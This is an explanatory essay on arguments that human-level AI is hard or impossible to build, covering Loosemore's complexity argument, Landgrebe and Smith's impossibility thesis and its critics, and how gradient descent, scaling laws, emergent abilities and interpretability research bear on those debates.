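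Theoretical psychology therefore combined copying with searching. Even thousands of experiments would cover only a tiny part of the space of possible mechanisms, so Loosemore proposed to concentrate them near the human design. He claimed that the few similar attempts had quickly produced impressive results. He was probably referring to connectionism, which models thought with networks of simple units and flourished in the 1980s. His own framework was a generalised version of it.

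The programme also required a new class of software tools. It produced no human-level system, but that is weak evidence against the proposal, since hardly anyone tried it. In a later online argument, Loosemore referred a critic to both papers and complained that nobody could expect "a voice of sanity" to get a hearing. AI research has become much more experimental, and laboratories now routinely train many variants of a network and keep the ones that do best. But they choose variants mainly by their performance on tasks, and make little attempt to stay close to human psychology.

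### Goertzel's middle position

Goertzel accepted more of the argument than Loosemore's other opponents did. In *A System-Theoretic Analysis of Focused Cognition*, Goertzel (2006) argued that the mind's complexity is not just an accident of evolution, because any system that has to do advanced thinking with severely limited computing resources will need many mechanisms with overlapping purposes. Goertzel wrote that this makes it "very difficult" to construct low-level mechanisms that produce the high-level behaviour a designer wants.

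Goertzel took this as a reason to design differently. He criticised designers who relied on one mechanism, such as logic, for everything, and those who drew a diagram of the mind and put a plausible algorithm in each box, trusting that the algorithms would work together. In his own design, Novamente, he tried to choose every mechanism with the whole system in mind, so that structures such as a sense of self would emerge as the mechanisms worked together. The drawback was that developers working on one component had to think about all the others. The emergence of a self was still a hypothesis in 2006, and Goertzel said that experiments had not yet shown it.

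Goertzel had long held this view. In a 2001 message, *How to help create a singularity*, he wrote that logic-based AI and AI based on self-organisation each had strengths, and that the key was to find out how they worked together.

On the AGI mailing list, Goertzel agreed that people would probably never tune all the parameters of an AGI from outside, and proposed that the system should tune itself. He recognized that the component doing the tuning would need tuning too, so he suggested giving each component a tuner slightly less complex than itself. A chain of such tuners could end with one simple enough for a person to set. Goertzel admitted that he had no formal definition of complexity to support this, and that Novamente did not literally have such a chain. He added that Loosemore's argument also depended on intuition.

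Loosemore replied with an example. Suppose an AGI stores a number with each statement to show how true it is, such as 0.9 for "I like cats". Suppose also that this scheme fails in a large system, and that the only designs that work store no such numbers but calculate a statement's truth from many connected symbols when needed. Loosemore asked how tuning could ever lead the failing system to abandon its stored numbers and reorganise itself. The system would have to be able to change its design as well as its settings.

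James Ratcliff, another member of the list, thought the two designs were more similar than this suggests. He suggested that the 0.9 might itself be a temporary result, calculated from a score of 1.0 for a direct statement and 0.8 for a fondness for one particular cat. Ratcliff argued that any way of representing knowledge would need some tuning. He also observed that nobody had shown whether either symbol systems or neural networks could scale up to an AGI.

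Loosemore's example shows that tuning cannot take a system beyond the range of its settings. This limit matters less when the range is wide. Adjusting a radio will never turn it into a camera, but changing the contents of a computer's memory can turn a calculator program into a chess program. If an AGI's settings were flexible enough, tuning them could amount to redesigning the system. Neither Goertzel nor Loosemore could say in advance how flexible the settings would need to be.

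### Working software and proofs about software

In March 2008 a blogger who had read the 2007 paper accepted that irreducible systems exist, but argued that unpredictability is a normal result of designing AI logically and no reason to stop designing it that way. If the builder of a planning program could predict its answers from the rules, the blogger argued, nobody would need the program. The blogger conceded that exact methods often follow from the statement of a problem but approximations usually don't, and that an AGI would need approximations at every step. Experiment might therefore have to take over from logic when someone built one.

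Loosemore replied that the blogger had misread the point. He was warning about mechanisms that no designer would think of including, not about the difficulty of computing a planner's answers. He expected the damage to be subtle. Engineers would never find a specific fault that they could recognise as the complexity problem and assign people to fix. Their project would stop short of human level, and nothing would show why. Their views were still closer than this reply suggests, since both Loosemore and the blogger recommended experiment for building an AGI.

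Another, less patient reader of the blog wrote that programmers have known since Turing that they cannot predict in general what programs will do. They also cannot prove software correct, the reader added ("subroutines, occasionally; whole systems, no"). Since programmers write working programs anyway, the reader asked why AI should be different.

The comment is right that unpredictability in general does not prevent good engineering. But programmers divide a job into parts with known purposes rather than picking programs at random from all possible ones, and when a test fails they can usually trace the failure to one of the parts. Most ordinary software is complicated in the way an airliner is. Loosemore was asking about a system in which engineers could not tell from a failed test what to change.

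The commenter was also too pessimistic about proof. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) notes that by 2005 the CompCert project had shown that people could prove a realistic compiler correct. A compiler translates programmers' code into machine instructions, and this one was a substantial piece of software.

Formal software verification used to require years of expert effort. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), from the AI company Anthropic and its partner Theorem, describes how the AI model Claude wrote proofs about the security of 123 open-source libraries, working from their compiled code. Claude also found bugs that people had missed for years. The proofs began from fuzz tests, which run a program on many varied inputs to see whether any of them makes it crash. Unlike these tests, which check only the inputs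 tried, a proof covers every input it is about.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply only to 239 starting points for tests, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of one type of processor running Linux. The number of possible inputs of that size has more than 150 million digits, so nobody could run the programs on all of them, but Claude proved that the programs would finish normally on every one. Reasoning can therefore establish that a system has a particular property even when the system is far too large to explore by running it.

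People can trust a proof written by an AI model without trusting the model. Martin Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction: AI will make formal verification go mainstream*, explains that a small, separately verified program checks each proof and rejects any invalid one, so the AI has to try again. If the model writes nonsense, the only harm is wasted effort.

These results answer the commenter's point but do little to answer Loosemore's. Verification starts with a finished program and a precisely stated property, such as "this program never reads memory it has no right to read", and the designer of an AGI has neither at the start. Nobody has written a definition of general intelligence that a proof checker could use, and even with one, someone would still have to find a program that met it. Claude, for example, can produce valid proofs about other software, but it is a trained neural network whose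 abilities nobody derived from a specification.

Proof may be more useful for safety, where people sometimes need only a limited guarantee. Michael Wilson (2005) made this argument in *Is complex emergence necessary for AGI?*, while explaining the position of the Singularity Institute, where Yudkowsky worked. The institute wanted to show that an AI's goals would stay within certain bounds, which didn't require predicting its thoughts or particular actions. Wilson accepted any amount of emergence within those bounds. He also thought that people could probably build an AI through emergence, "given enough brute force, neuroscience and/or luck", but that this would be a very bad idea because the AI's goals would probably be hostile to human ones.

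Wilson's distinction is sound, and the proofs of October 2026 illustrate it well. They also show how far the institute's project had to go, because "the goals stay within bounds" is much harder to define than "the program does not crash", especially if the goals are spread across millions of adjusted numbers. Wilson acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether a practical design could meet the requirement.

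### Fifty years of failure

Loosemore believed that the history of AI supported him. In 2008 he wrote that if the problem was real and researchers ignored it, they would take up new approaches and abandon them when progress stalled. They would make progress in narrow areas without ever combining the results, and would prove many theorems about idealised versions of the problem. He thought this was exactly what had happened over the previous fifty years.

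The description was reasonably accurate, but other explanations predict much the same history. The most obvious is that researchers had too little computing power and data. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher, estimated in the late 1990s that a computer would need to perform about 100 trillion instructions a second to match the human brain. For most of the preceding decades, AI programs had run on machines that performed about a million. Programs on such machines could handle only narrow tasks, and researchers who could not test large systems had good reason to work on theory.

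Bayes' rule shows how little the failures can tell us. Let F be the fifty years of failure, C the hypothesis that complexity caused them, and S the hypothesis that a shortage of computing power and data did:

$$\frac{P(C\mid F)}{P(S\mid F)}=\frac{P(F\mid C)}{P(F\mid S)}\times\frac{P(C)}{P(S)}$$

The left side is how much more likely C is than S once we know about the failures, and the last fraction is how much more likely C was before we knew about them. Suppose the failures had a probability of 99% if complexity was the cause and 95% if shortage was. The first fraction on the right is then about 1.04. Someone who initially thought the two hypotheses equally likely would now give complexity 51% and shortage 49%.

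The hypotheses predict different results when researchers get bigger computers and more data. If shortage was the cause, broadly the same methods should start to work and keep improving as the resources grow. If complexity was the cause, the systems should improve for a while and then stall below human level. The shortage explanation can become an excuse too, if its supporters answer every failure by asking for a larger computer, though each larger computer at least provides a new test.

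Loosemore did not expect a decisive test. He wrote that if the field ignored the problem, it "would never come across any clear evidence" that he was right, because researchers could always tell themselves that AI was harder than they had thought and needed more work. Critics can fairly object that this protects the theory from refutation. It also undermines his own use of history, because if years of failure never provide clear evidence of the problem, then the field's first fifty years did not provide it either.

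The theory is partly testable, because a tidy design that reached human-level intelligence would refute it. The theory would have gained support if theoretical psychology had succeeded quickly while other approaches stalled.

Loosemore's final argument was for caution. He argued that ignoring a risk of unknown size could do so much harm that researchers should assume the worst. This is a good reason for some researchers to try his approach, but a much weaker reason for everyone to switch to it. Nobody knew the chances that theoretical psychology would succeed either, and a field that put all its effort into copying the human mind would lose just as much if that approach failed.

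## Is human-level AI impossible because the brain is a complex system?

Loosemore thought that people could build an AGI if they changed their methods, but Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith think that no method will ever work. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* came out in August 2022, a few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They accept that the brain obeys the laws of physics, but they think nobody can obtain the mathematics a machine would need, so faster computers or more memory wouldn't help.

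### The argument

The book's argument, in simplified form, is this:

1. An AGI needs intelligence at least comparable to that of human beings.
2. The only way to engineer such intelligence is to emulate the human neurocognitive system in software.
3. To emulate a system, engineers need a mathematical model that predicts its behaviour.
4. Nobody can build a model of this kind for a complex system.
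5. The human neurocognitive system is a complex system.
6. Therefore, AGI is impossible.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them. Landgrebe and Smith mean "impossible" in a strong sense. They compare building an AGI to solving the halting problem, which Turing proved no procedure can do for every program. They also rule out machines with the general cognitive abilities of a crow.

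By "complex" they mean something more physical than Loosemore did. Simon (2023), a philosopher who reviewed the book, sets out the seven features that it attributes to complex systems:

- Elements come and go, and the types of element and interaction can change too.
- Interactions depend on which elements take part, and an element's function can change.
- All four basic forces of physics typically act together.
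- The system is non-ergodic, so averages over its possible states don't reveal the path it will take.
- A supply of energy keeps it from settling into equilibrium.
- Its boundary with its surroundings keeps shifting.
- It is chaotic.

The book also describes complex systems as ones that nobody can model well enough for reliable technological use. Rapaport (2024), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that this comes close to making the fourth premise true by definition. If this description is a definition, Landgrebe and Smith would have to show that nobody can model the brain that well before they could call it complex. Defining complexity by the seven features avoids this circularity, because a scientist can look for them without trying to build a model. But then someone has to show that systems with these features can't be modelled that well.

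Simon doubts that the properties of complex systems put them out of a computer's reach, because software can arguably have those properties too. For example, as a neural network trains, its parameters evolve, the data it samples can change, and it can get stuck in one region of the possible parameter values. Simon also notes that researchers disagree about how chaotic a healthy brain is.

### Learning from a world that keeps changing

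In a later paper, Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, put most of the weight on non-ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one case for a long time gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once:

$$\frac{x_1+x_2+\cdots+x_n}{n}\;\longrightarrow\;\mu\qquad\text{as } n \text{ grows}$$

Here x₁, x₂ and so on are measurements of one case at successive times, n is the number of measurements, and μ is the average over all possible cases.

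They take an example of a non-ergodic process from Ole Peters's work on economics. In each round of a gamble, a player's wealth is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6, with equal probability. Suppose four players start with $100 each and between them get the four possible results of two rounds. They end with $225, $90, $90 and $36. The average has risen to $110.25, but three of the four have lost money. Over many rounds, the average over all possible players grows by 5% a round, while almost every player's wealth shrinks by about 5% a round.

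This matters for machine learning because a learning program fits a model to past examples. Statistical theory can guarantee that the model will do well on new examples, but only if they come from the same distribution, meaning the same kinds of cases in the same proportions. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human behaviour and its surroundings never stay within a fixed distribution, so the guarantee never applies.

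A few lines of arithmetic describe the gamble completely, so being non-ergodic does not by itself prevent a system from being modelled. Landgrebe and Smith reply that real complex systems lack the gamble's regularity. But a method can work without a guarantee that it will. Someone who learned to drive in one city has no guarantee of driving safely in another, yet most people manage it. Landgrebe and Smith accept that human brains respond well to new situations without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. Since at least one kind of physical system has this ability, they need to explain why nobody could build another.

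One answer to Landgrebe and Smith draws on the physicist David Deutsch's proposal that a universal quantum computer could simulate any finite physical system, which would include a brain. They reply that this principle is a conjecture, and that a simulation would need the starting state of roughly 10²⁶ particles, along with the environment that the brain exchanges energy with. Their objection is the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models, and they do not claim that the brain's dynamics would be uncomputable if known.

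This is a weaker claim than the one promised in the book. "Unobtainable in practice" describes a limit on what people can find out, whereas the halting problem is unsolvable even for someone who knows every line of every program.

In the second edition of their book (2025), Landgrebe and Smith kept the core argument and added a chapter on the status of physics. In it they argue that physics provides only very incomplete models of nature and so does not support Deutsch's principle. The new edition also discusses practical intelligence, the unconscious skill that guides most human behaviour, and they say that no suitable training data for it could ever exist.

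### Difficult or impossible?

Rapaport, a computer scientist at Smith's university, distinguishes the claim that nobody currently knows a mathematical method for modelling complex systems from the claim that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second claim, but their evidence supports only the first. They review the existing methods, explain why each fails, and cite Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg as having concluded that the necessary advance would never come.

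Turing proved that the halting problem is unsolvable by assuming that a solution existed and deriving a contradiction. Rapaport points out that the book contains no proof of this kind. He also rejects its comparison of AGI to a perpetual motion machine. Such a machine would break well-established laws of physics, and nobody has identified a law that an adequate model of the mind would break.

Smith's words fit Rapaport's reading. He said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022) that overcoming the barriers would take a mathematical revolution greater than the invention of calculus, and added, "We are not holding our breath." That is a reason to expect a long wait, but it doesn't prove that the revolution cannot happen.

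Rapaport also argues that an imperfect model may be enough. In their book, Landgrebe and Smith demand that self-driving cars have the reliability of mathematical proof. Rapaport would compare the cars' accidents with those of human drivers, who are far from perfect. Every model leaves something out, and people also act on incomplete knowledge. Landgrebe and Smith have since denied that perfection is part of their argument. They say nobody has any idea how to emulate intelligence at any level of exactness, but this is again a claim about what people know now.

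These replies do not show that AGI is possible. Rapaport himself thought in 2024 that language models such as ChatGPT only appeared to reason, remember and revise their beliefs, and that statistical networks alone would not produce AGI. But he argued that nobody had shown that the missing abilities were uncomputable.

### Matching a person without copying the brain

The argument's weakest premise is that engineers must emulate the human neurocognitive system. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin: "We still don't understand feathers, but we can fly." Rapaport distinguishes emulating a system, which means following the same procedure, from simulating it, which means getting the same results by any procedure. For example, two programs can sort the same list correctly using different procedures.

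The book's own definition of AGI supports this objection. Landgrebe and Smith count a machine as an AGI if it can cope with the problems of the human world about as well as people do. This definition does not require the machine to work like a brain.

In a related argument, Simon says that forecasters may be unable to predict exactly when and where a particular hurricane will reach land, but they can build models that behave as hurricanes generally do. Similarly, uploading a particular person's mind might require an exact copy of that person's brain, but an AGI would only need to have human-level intelligence.

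Another of Landgrebe and Smith's arguments for their conclusion does not depend on copying the brain. The world is full of complex systems, such as the weather and the stock market, and they argue that a machine would need adequate models of these systems to cope with them. Simon asks whether people cope with hurricanes and market crashes. If they do, they use rough and often mistaken models, and a machine could do the same. If they don't, a machine could match human intelligence without coping either.

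The premise that engineers need a model before they can build anything is also doubtful. *Your Book Review* (2023), an anonymous reader's review on Astral Codex Ten, observes that people build complex systems they don't understand all the time. Landgrebe and Smith's earlier paper, *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), acknowledges that training a neural network can produce equations that people could not have written and often cannot understand. A model therefore doesn't have to come from a person who has understood the system, though this doesn't show that training can find a good enough one.

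### A theorem about a different kind of complexity

Computer scientists measure the complexity of a problem by how the number of steps needed to solve it grows with the problem's size, n. When n is 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰. They call a problem intractable if no method can keep the number of steps below some fixed power of n, such as n² or n³.

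This computational complexity has little to do with complex systems. Each step of Conway's Life takes little computation, even when the patterns are surprising. Finding the shortest route through a list of cities involves no parts that interact over time, yet nobody knows a fast method that works for every list.

A second impossibility argument uses complexity in this sense. van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, present a proof that learning human-like behaviour from data is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under idealised conditions and tries to learn how people behave from examples. Each example pairs a situation with a behaviour. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, quotes the formal version of the task. Given a number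 K and a way to sample examples from a distribution D, the engineer must find an algorithm A, with a description no longer than K, such that

$$P(A\text{ chooses a right behaviour for }s)\;\ge\;\frac{R(s)}{N}+\epsilon(n)$$

Here s is a situation of size n drawn from D, N is the number of possible behaviours, and R(s) is how many of them count as right in that situation. If 5 of 100 behaviours are right, choosing at random succeeds 5% of the time, and A must do better than that by the margin ε(n). The theorem rests on these assumptions:

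- D can be any distribution that a program can sample in polynomial time, meaning in a number of steps below some fixed power of n.
- The same learning method has to work whatever D is.
- The method must find a suitable A with probability at least δ(n). Both δ(n) and ε(n) can be small, but for large n each must be at least 1/nᵈ for some fixed d.
- No fast method exists for the class of problems called NP-hard, even if the method can make random choices. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

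The proof starts from a problem already known to be intractable under the last assumption. Someone receives examples of questions with their yes-or-no answers, and a promise that one of two things is true. Either some short, fast program always gives the right answer, or no short program does noticeably better than chance, and the task is to say which. If Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the examples and test the resulting program on new ones. If the program beat chance, the first possibility would be true, and if she kept failing, the second would be. She would have solved an intractable problem quickly, so no such learning method exists.

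The theorem concerns the time needed to find a program with the right behaviour from examples, and a short one may still exist. Landgrebe and Smith see an obstacle before the search begins, because they deny that human behaviour provides a stable distribution to sample from.

Guerzhoy objects that the meaning of D changes during the argument. Informally, D is the distribution of human behaviour, but in the proof it is any distribution that a program can sample quickly. Human behaviour is far more structured than that; human chess players, for instance, follow the rules of chess. The proof shows that no fast method can learn from every distribution, and computer scientists have known for decades that some easily computed functions are impossible to learn efficiently.

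To show that the reasoning is flawed, Guerzhoy applies it to recognising the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known image collection. The mathematics would be the same, so learning that task should also be intractable, but neural networks learned it years ago. The reasoning would even rule out learning to tell dark pictures from bright ones.

Guerzhoy's objection succeeds because a general problem can be intractable even when many particular cases are easy, and van Rooij and colleagues would need to show that human behaviour is one of the hard cases. They argue that their idealised conditions make the result a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. But Dr. Ingenia's task requires a method that handles every distribution, which the real task may not require, so the real task could be easier.

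Guerzhoy considers a possible repair based on people's ability to carry out algorithms. Some algorithms scramble their inputs so thoroughly that nobody can learn them from inputs and outputs alone. If human behaviour included enough of these, parts of it would be unlearnable. But people usually need pen and paper for long calculations, and a learner that saw the written steps would have a much easier task. Guerzhoy does not claim to have proved that human behaviour can be learned, and nobody else has proved it.

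### What happened to the predictions

Landgrebe and Smith made their most specific claims about conversation in 2019. They wrote that developers could not use reinforcement learning, which trains a program by scoring its actions, to build convincing dialogue systems, because there was nothing in a conversation to score. ChatGPT's developers showed that this was wrong by asking people to rank alternative answers, training a second network to predict the rankings, and using its predictions as scores.

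Landgrebe and Smith also argued that models that look only at the previous step fail when a remark depends on something said several turns earlier. Language models now take in the whole conversation, up to a length limit. In another example, a salmon catches a smelt "because it was quick", and an otter then catches "it" because it was slow. They said that a machine would have to be given the background knowledge to interpret such sentences. Language models learn much of that knowledge from ordinary text, without anyone preparing it for them, and routinely handle pronouns like these.

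In one test, GPT-2, an early language model, correctly answered only 4.1% of questions like "Largest state in the US by land mass?" Landgrebe and Smith cited this as evidence that such models could do little in dialogue. But developers later built much larger models of the same general type that answer such questions easily.

Chatbots have only partly refuted the book's claim about data. As Rapaport quotes it, the claim is that people cannot "even begin to collect" enough data to train a network to respond appropriately to any given conversation as a whole. In 2025 and 2026 chatbots conversed at length on almost any subject, so developers had at least begun to collect that data. But because the claim covers *any* conversation, a defender can still point to those that chatbots handle badly. People would fail this test too, since they also miss puns and misread each other.

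In October 2026 Landgrebe and Smith made a new prediction, that tests with constantly renewed material would show that machines "will not be able to cope with token sequences" absent from their training data. Tokens are the words and pieces of words that a language model processes. Read literally, the prediction was already false, because models deal with such sequences in almost every long conversation. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ sequences of ten tokens, and a training text of 100 trillion tokens contains at most 10¹⁴ of them. Even if only one sequence in 10²⁰ made sense, sensible sequences would outnumber those in the training text ten trillion to one.

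Defenders of the argument may mean that machines will fail on unfamiliar kinds of problems. The security proofs that Claude wrote in 2026 are some evidence against this, because Claude was proving new theorems about particular programs. A defender could still say that the methods of proof were familiar. No result can settle this until someone specifies how different a problem has to be to count as unfamiliar.

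Landgrebe and Smith have a fair complaint about benchmarks. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks on which the best systems scored near 80%. It had found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions, a sign that the answers had leaked into the training data, which inflates scores. But OpenAI had also examined 138 tasks that a strong model did not consistently solve, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Some of the tests rejected working solutions, which makes scores too low.

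Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that flawed benchmarks don't support their thesis that no machine will *ever* achieve AGI. No number of failures could prove this thesis and only a success could refute it, so it matters what counts as a success. In 2019 they wrote that only a machine with AGI could converse "seamlessly and appropriately" as a social companion. After ChatGPT appeared, they classed it as narrow AI, arguing that it responds only to prompts related to its training material. Since that material covers almost every subject people write about, a critic would struggle to find a conversation that Landgrebe and Smith would have to accept as a counterexample.

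The claim about crows is also hard to test, because a crow can find food in an unfamiliar wood but can't do many things that a language model can. Landgrebe and Smith could make it testable by naming tasks for a robot, such as foraging and escaping from predators in unfamiliar places.

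## Does training a network avoid the design problem?

Loosemore criticised designers who decide what each small part of a mind should do. Nobody makes those decisions for the neural networks behind current AI systems. People choose the data, an architecture (the kinds of units and how they connect) and an objective (a measure of how wrong each output is). A training program then adjusts billions of connection strengths, called weights, which start as random numbers.

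Most language models are transformers, which have two main kinds of component. Attention layers move information between the words of a text, and other layers process the information at each position (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*). In the main stage of training, the objective is to predict the next token. Neither the layers nor the objective contains anything about cups, grammar or geography.

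### One step of gradient descent

Gradient descent adjusts the weights, and it also found the rules behind the self-repairing butterflies. A network with two weights is enough to show how the method works. The network multiplies its input x by w₁ and then by w₂, so its output is w₁w₂x. Suppose that x is 1, the right output y is 3, and the weights start at w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 2. The output is 2, and the squared error E is (2 − 3)² = 1.

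The gradient is a list that gives, for each weight, how fast the error changes as that weight increases:

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial w_1}=2(w_1w_2x-y)\,w_2x=-4\qquad \frac{\partial E}{\partial w_2}=2(w_1w_2x-y)\,w_1x=-2$$

Both numbers are negative, so raising either weight reduces the error, and raising w₁ does so twice as fast. The program multiplies the gradient by a small step size, here 0.05, and subtracts the result from the weights. w₁ becomes 1.2 and w₂ becomes 2.1. The output is now 2.52 and the squared error is 0.23. A second step brings the output to 2.81 and the squared error to 0.04.

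Even these two weights interact, because the benefit of changing w₁ depends on the value of w₂. Gradient descent handles this by recalculating the gradient from the current values after every step. In a large network, a procedure called backpropagation works backwards from the error and finds the gradient for every weight at once, using about as much computation as running the network a few times. Testing the weights one by one would take a separate run for each.

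Random changes are much less efficient than following the gradient. A small random change to all the weights reduces the error about half the time, but in a network with N weights, its effect is typically only 1/√N as large as that of an equal-sized change along the gradient. With a billion weights, that is about 1/30,000.

Gradient descent, like the search for ten missing mechanisms, works only when partial success can be measured. Language model training meets this condition, because raising the probability of the correct next word from 2.0% to 2.1% is a measurable improvement.

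None of this guarantees a good result. Training could stop at weights that no small change improves, even though much better ones exist. The theorem of van Rooij and colleagues also implies that no fast method can learn every possible pattern, if a widely held assumption about computation is true. People learned mostly by experiment that gradient descent works well on large networks.

### "The Bitter Lesson"

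The best-known argument for learning over design is *The Bitter Lesson*, a short essay by Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton (2019) looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation work best "by a large margin". Computation kept getting cheaper, and far more of it became available over slightly more time than a typical project takes. Most researchers had worked as if their computing power would never grow, in which case building in human knowledge would be one of the only ways to improve a program.

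Sutton's second point, which the online note *The bitter lesson of AI research* reproduces, is closer to Loosemore's. He argues that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so researchers should stop looking for simple ways to think about space, objects or other agents, and should build in only methods that can find and capture this complexity.

Sutton and Loosemore see the complexity in different places, though. Sutton attributes it to the outside world, which contains endless detail, so hand design would fail even if people could understand every piece of knowledge a mind needs. Loosemore thought the interactions between a mind's parts would make hand design fail even if there were little to write down. The failure of hand-built systems and the success of trained ones fit both explanations, so they don't show that Loosemore's was right.

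The success of training does not refute Loosemore's claim about method, because nobody found the weights of ChatGPT or Claude by reasoning backwards from the behaviour they wanted.

Loosemore's forecasts about the alternatives did much worse. Of the three options he gave designers, he preferred copying human cognition, and he guessed that searching might take a computer the size of a planet. Training is a search, but it starts from regular rows of nearly identical units, makes little attempt to copy human psychology, and runs in ordinary data centres. Goertzel's suggestion that an AGI should tune itself looks better in hindsight than Loosemore's reply that tuning could never reorganise a failing design. The weights of a large network are flexible enough that tuning can create new mechanisms.

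Training also weakens the diagnosis. Gradient descent turns a target for the whole system into a change for each part, as with the butterflies. Researchers lacked a target for intelligence that a program could measure, and predicting the next token proved a surprisingly good substitute. Krakauer and colleagues note that it produced a command of syntax, working computer code and factual recall, which many people did not expect.

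Training lets an engineer get the behaviour without knowing which parts produce it. A global-local disconnect could still exist after training, and it would make the network hard to predict, explain and control.

### Predicting the average error

Training a large model is expensive, so developers want to know in advance how good it will be. They train a series of small models, measure the errors and extend the curve. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that a language model's error falls smoothly as its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it increase. Such a measured relationship is called a scaling law. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind fitted this one:

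$$L(N,D)=1.69+\frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}}+\frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}$$

L is the average error in predicting the next token, N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. Training uses roughly 6 × N × D arithmetic operations of computing power. The error for a single token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave the correct token, so a lower L means the model typically gave correct tokens a higher probability.

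The DeepMind team's model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it an error of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the correct token. A model with ten times the weights and ten times the data would need a hundred times the computing power. Its predicted error is 1.69 + 0.038 + 0.086 = 1.814, or a typical probability of about 16%.

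The measured constants in the 2022 formula are less certain than they look. When researchers at Epoch AI refitted the formula in 2024, the error that no increase in model size or data would remove came out at 1.82 instead of 1.69. The formula also doesn't cover reinforcement learning or lengthy reasoning before answering, both of which developers have since added.

Scaling laws resemble the gas law more than Newton's derivation of the ellipse, because they summarise the combined effect of billions of interacting weights without tracking any of them. Nobody derived the exponents 0.34 and 0.28 from the rules by which a transformer's units respond to each other, so the disconnect in Loosemore's strict sense remains. But developers can work around it by forecasting a large system's behaviour from that of smaller ones, which doesn't require the local rules. Loosemore's warning that a project would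 stall for no visible reason is much weaker if its engineers can check at each size whether the system performs as the curve predicts.

### Abilities that appear suddenly

People use language models for specific tasks, such as adding numbers or finding bugs, and they can't predict when a model will be able to do these from a formula for its average error. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it, large models have it, and it could not have been predicted by extrapolating from the small models' performance. Krakauer and colleagues give the example of adding three-digit numbers. A model with 6 billion weights got 1% of the answers right, one with 13 billion got 8%, and one with 175 billion got 80%.

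Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that some of these jumps come from the way researchers score answers. Suppose every answer has three digits, and a model must get all three right to score a point. If it gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p³. With invented values of 22%, 43% and 93% for p, the scores would be about 1%, 8% and 80%, so steady progress on single digits can look like a sudden leap in arithmetic.

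The reply is only partly reassuring. Two correct digits out of three are no use to someone who needs a correct sum, so the jump is real for them. To predict it, developers must know which smoothly changing quantity underlies the ability, and they won't know that for an ability nobody has thought to test. Krakauer and colleagues also report that other researchers question how many of the jumps disappear when the scoring changes.

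Krakauer and colleagues object to calling sudden abilities "emergent", and their objection applies to most of the roughly 100 papers in the survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025). A program also improves abruptly when its programmer writes the last loop it needs to work, but nobody would call that emergence. The comparison with water freezing is not very close either, because temperature is a single number, whereas the "scale" of a language model refers to a huge body of text, billions of changing weights, or both.

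Krakauer and colleagues would accept that an ability is emergent if researchers looked inside the network and found that it had reorganised itself around a simpler description of its task. One candidate is OthelloGPT, a small transformer trained only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board inside it, though nobody had described the board to the network. But a later study argued that this representation was a large collection of rules of thumb, and there was only weak evidence that the network relied on it to choose moves. Krakauer and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergence in language models is provocative but incomplete.

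A network could be emergent in both their sense and Loosemore's if researchers found by experiment a few large-scale quantities that predict its behaviour but could never derive them from the weights. Engineers could still use those quantities to control the network.

Krakauer and colleagues also doubt that language models are intelligent, even where their abilities are emergent. They define intelligence as doing more with less, as a mathematician does by explaining many facts with a few ideas, and they compare language models to a vast set of calculators. Because this is a test of efficiency, a system could fail it and still do the full range of people's intellectual work, which would make it an AGI.

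### Looking inside a trained network

The disconnect is easier to study in trained networks than in brains, because researchers can read every weight exactly, run the same input repeatedly, and change any part to see what happens. If they still could not explain a network's behaviour, that would be stronger evidence for Loosemore's argument than any difficulty in explaining brains.

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic tried this with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They built an approximate copy of it from 30 million "features", units that often stand for something a person can name, and traced which features influenced which. When they asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the original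 model and switched on those for California, it answered "Sacramento".

They also gave the model the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". Before the model wrote any of the second line, features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active, and altering those features changed how the line ended. Nobody had programmed the model to plan its rhymes.

These experiments are good evidence that parts of a trained network work in ways people can understand. But the method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the researchers tried, and even for those it captured only a small fraction of what the model was doing. The researchers compare trained networks to living organisms, which are intricate even though evolution follows simple principles.

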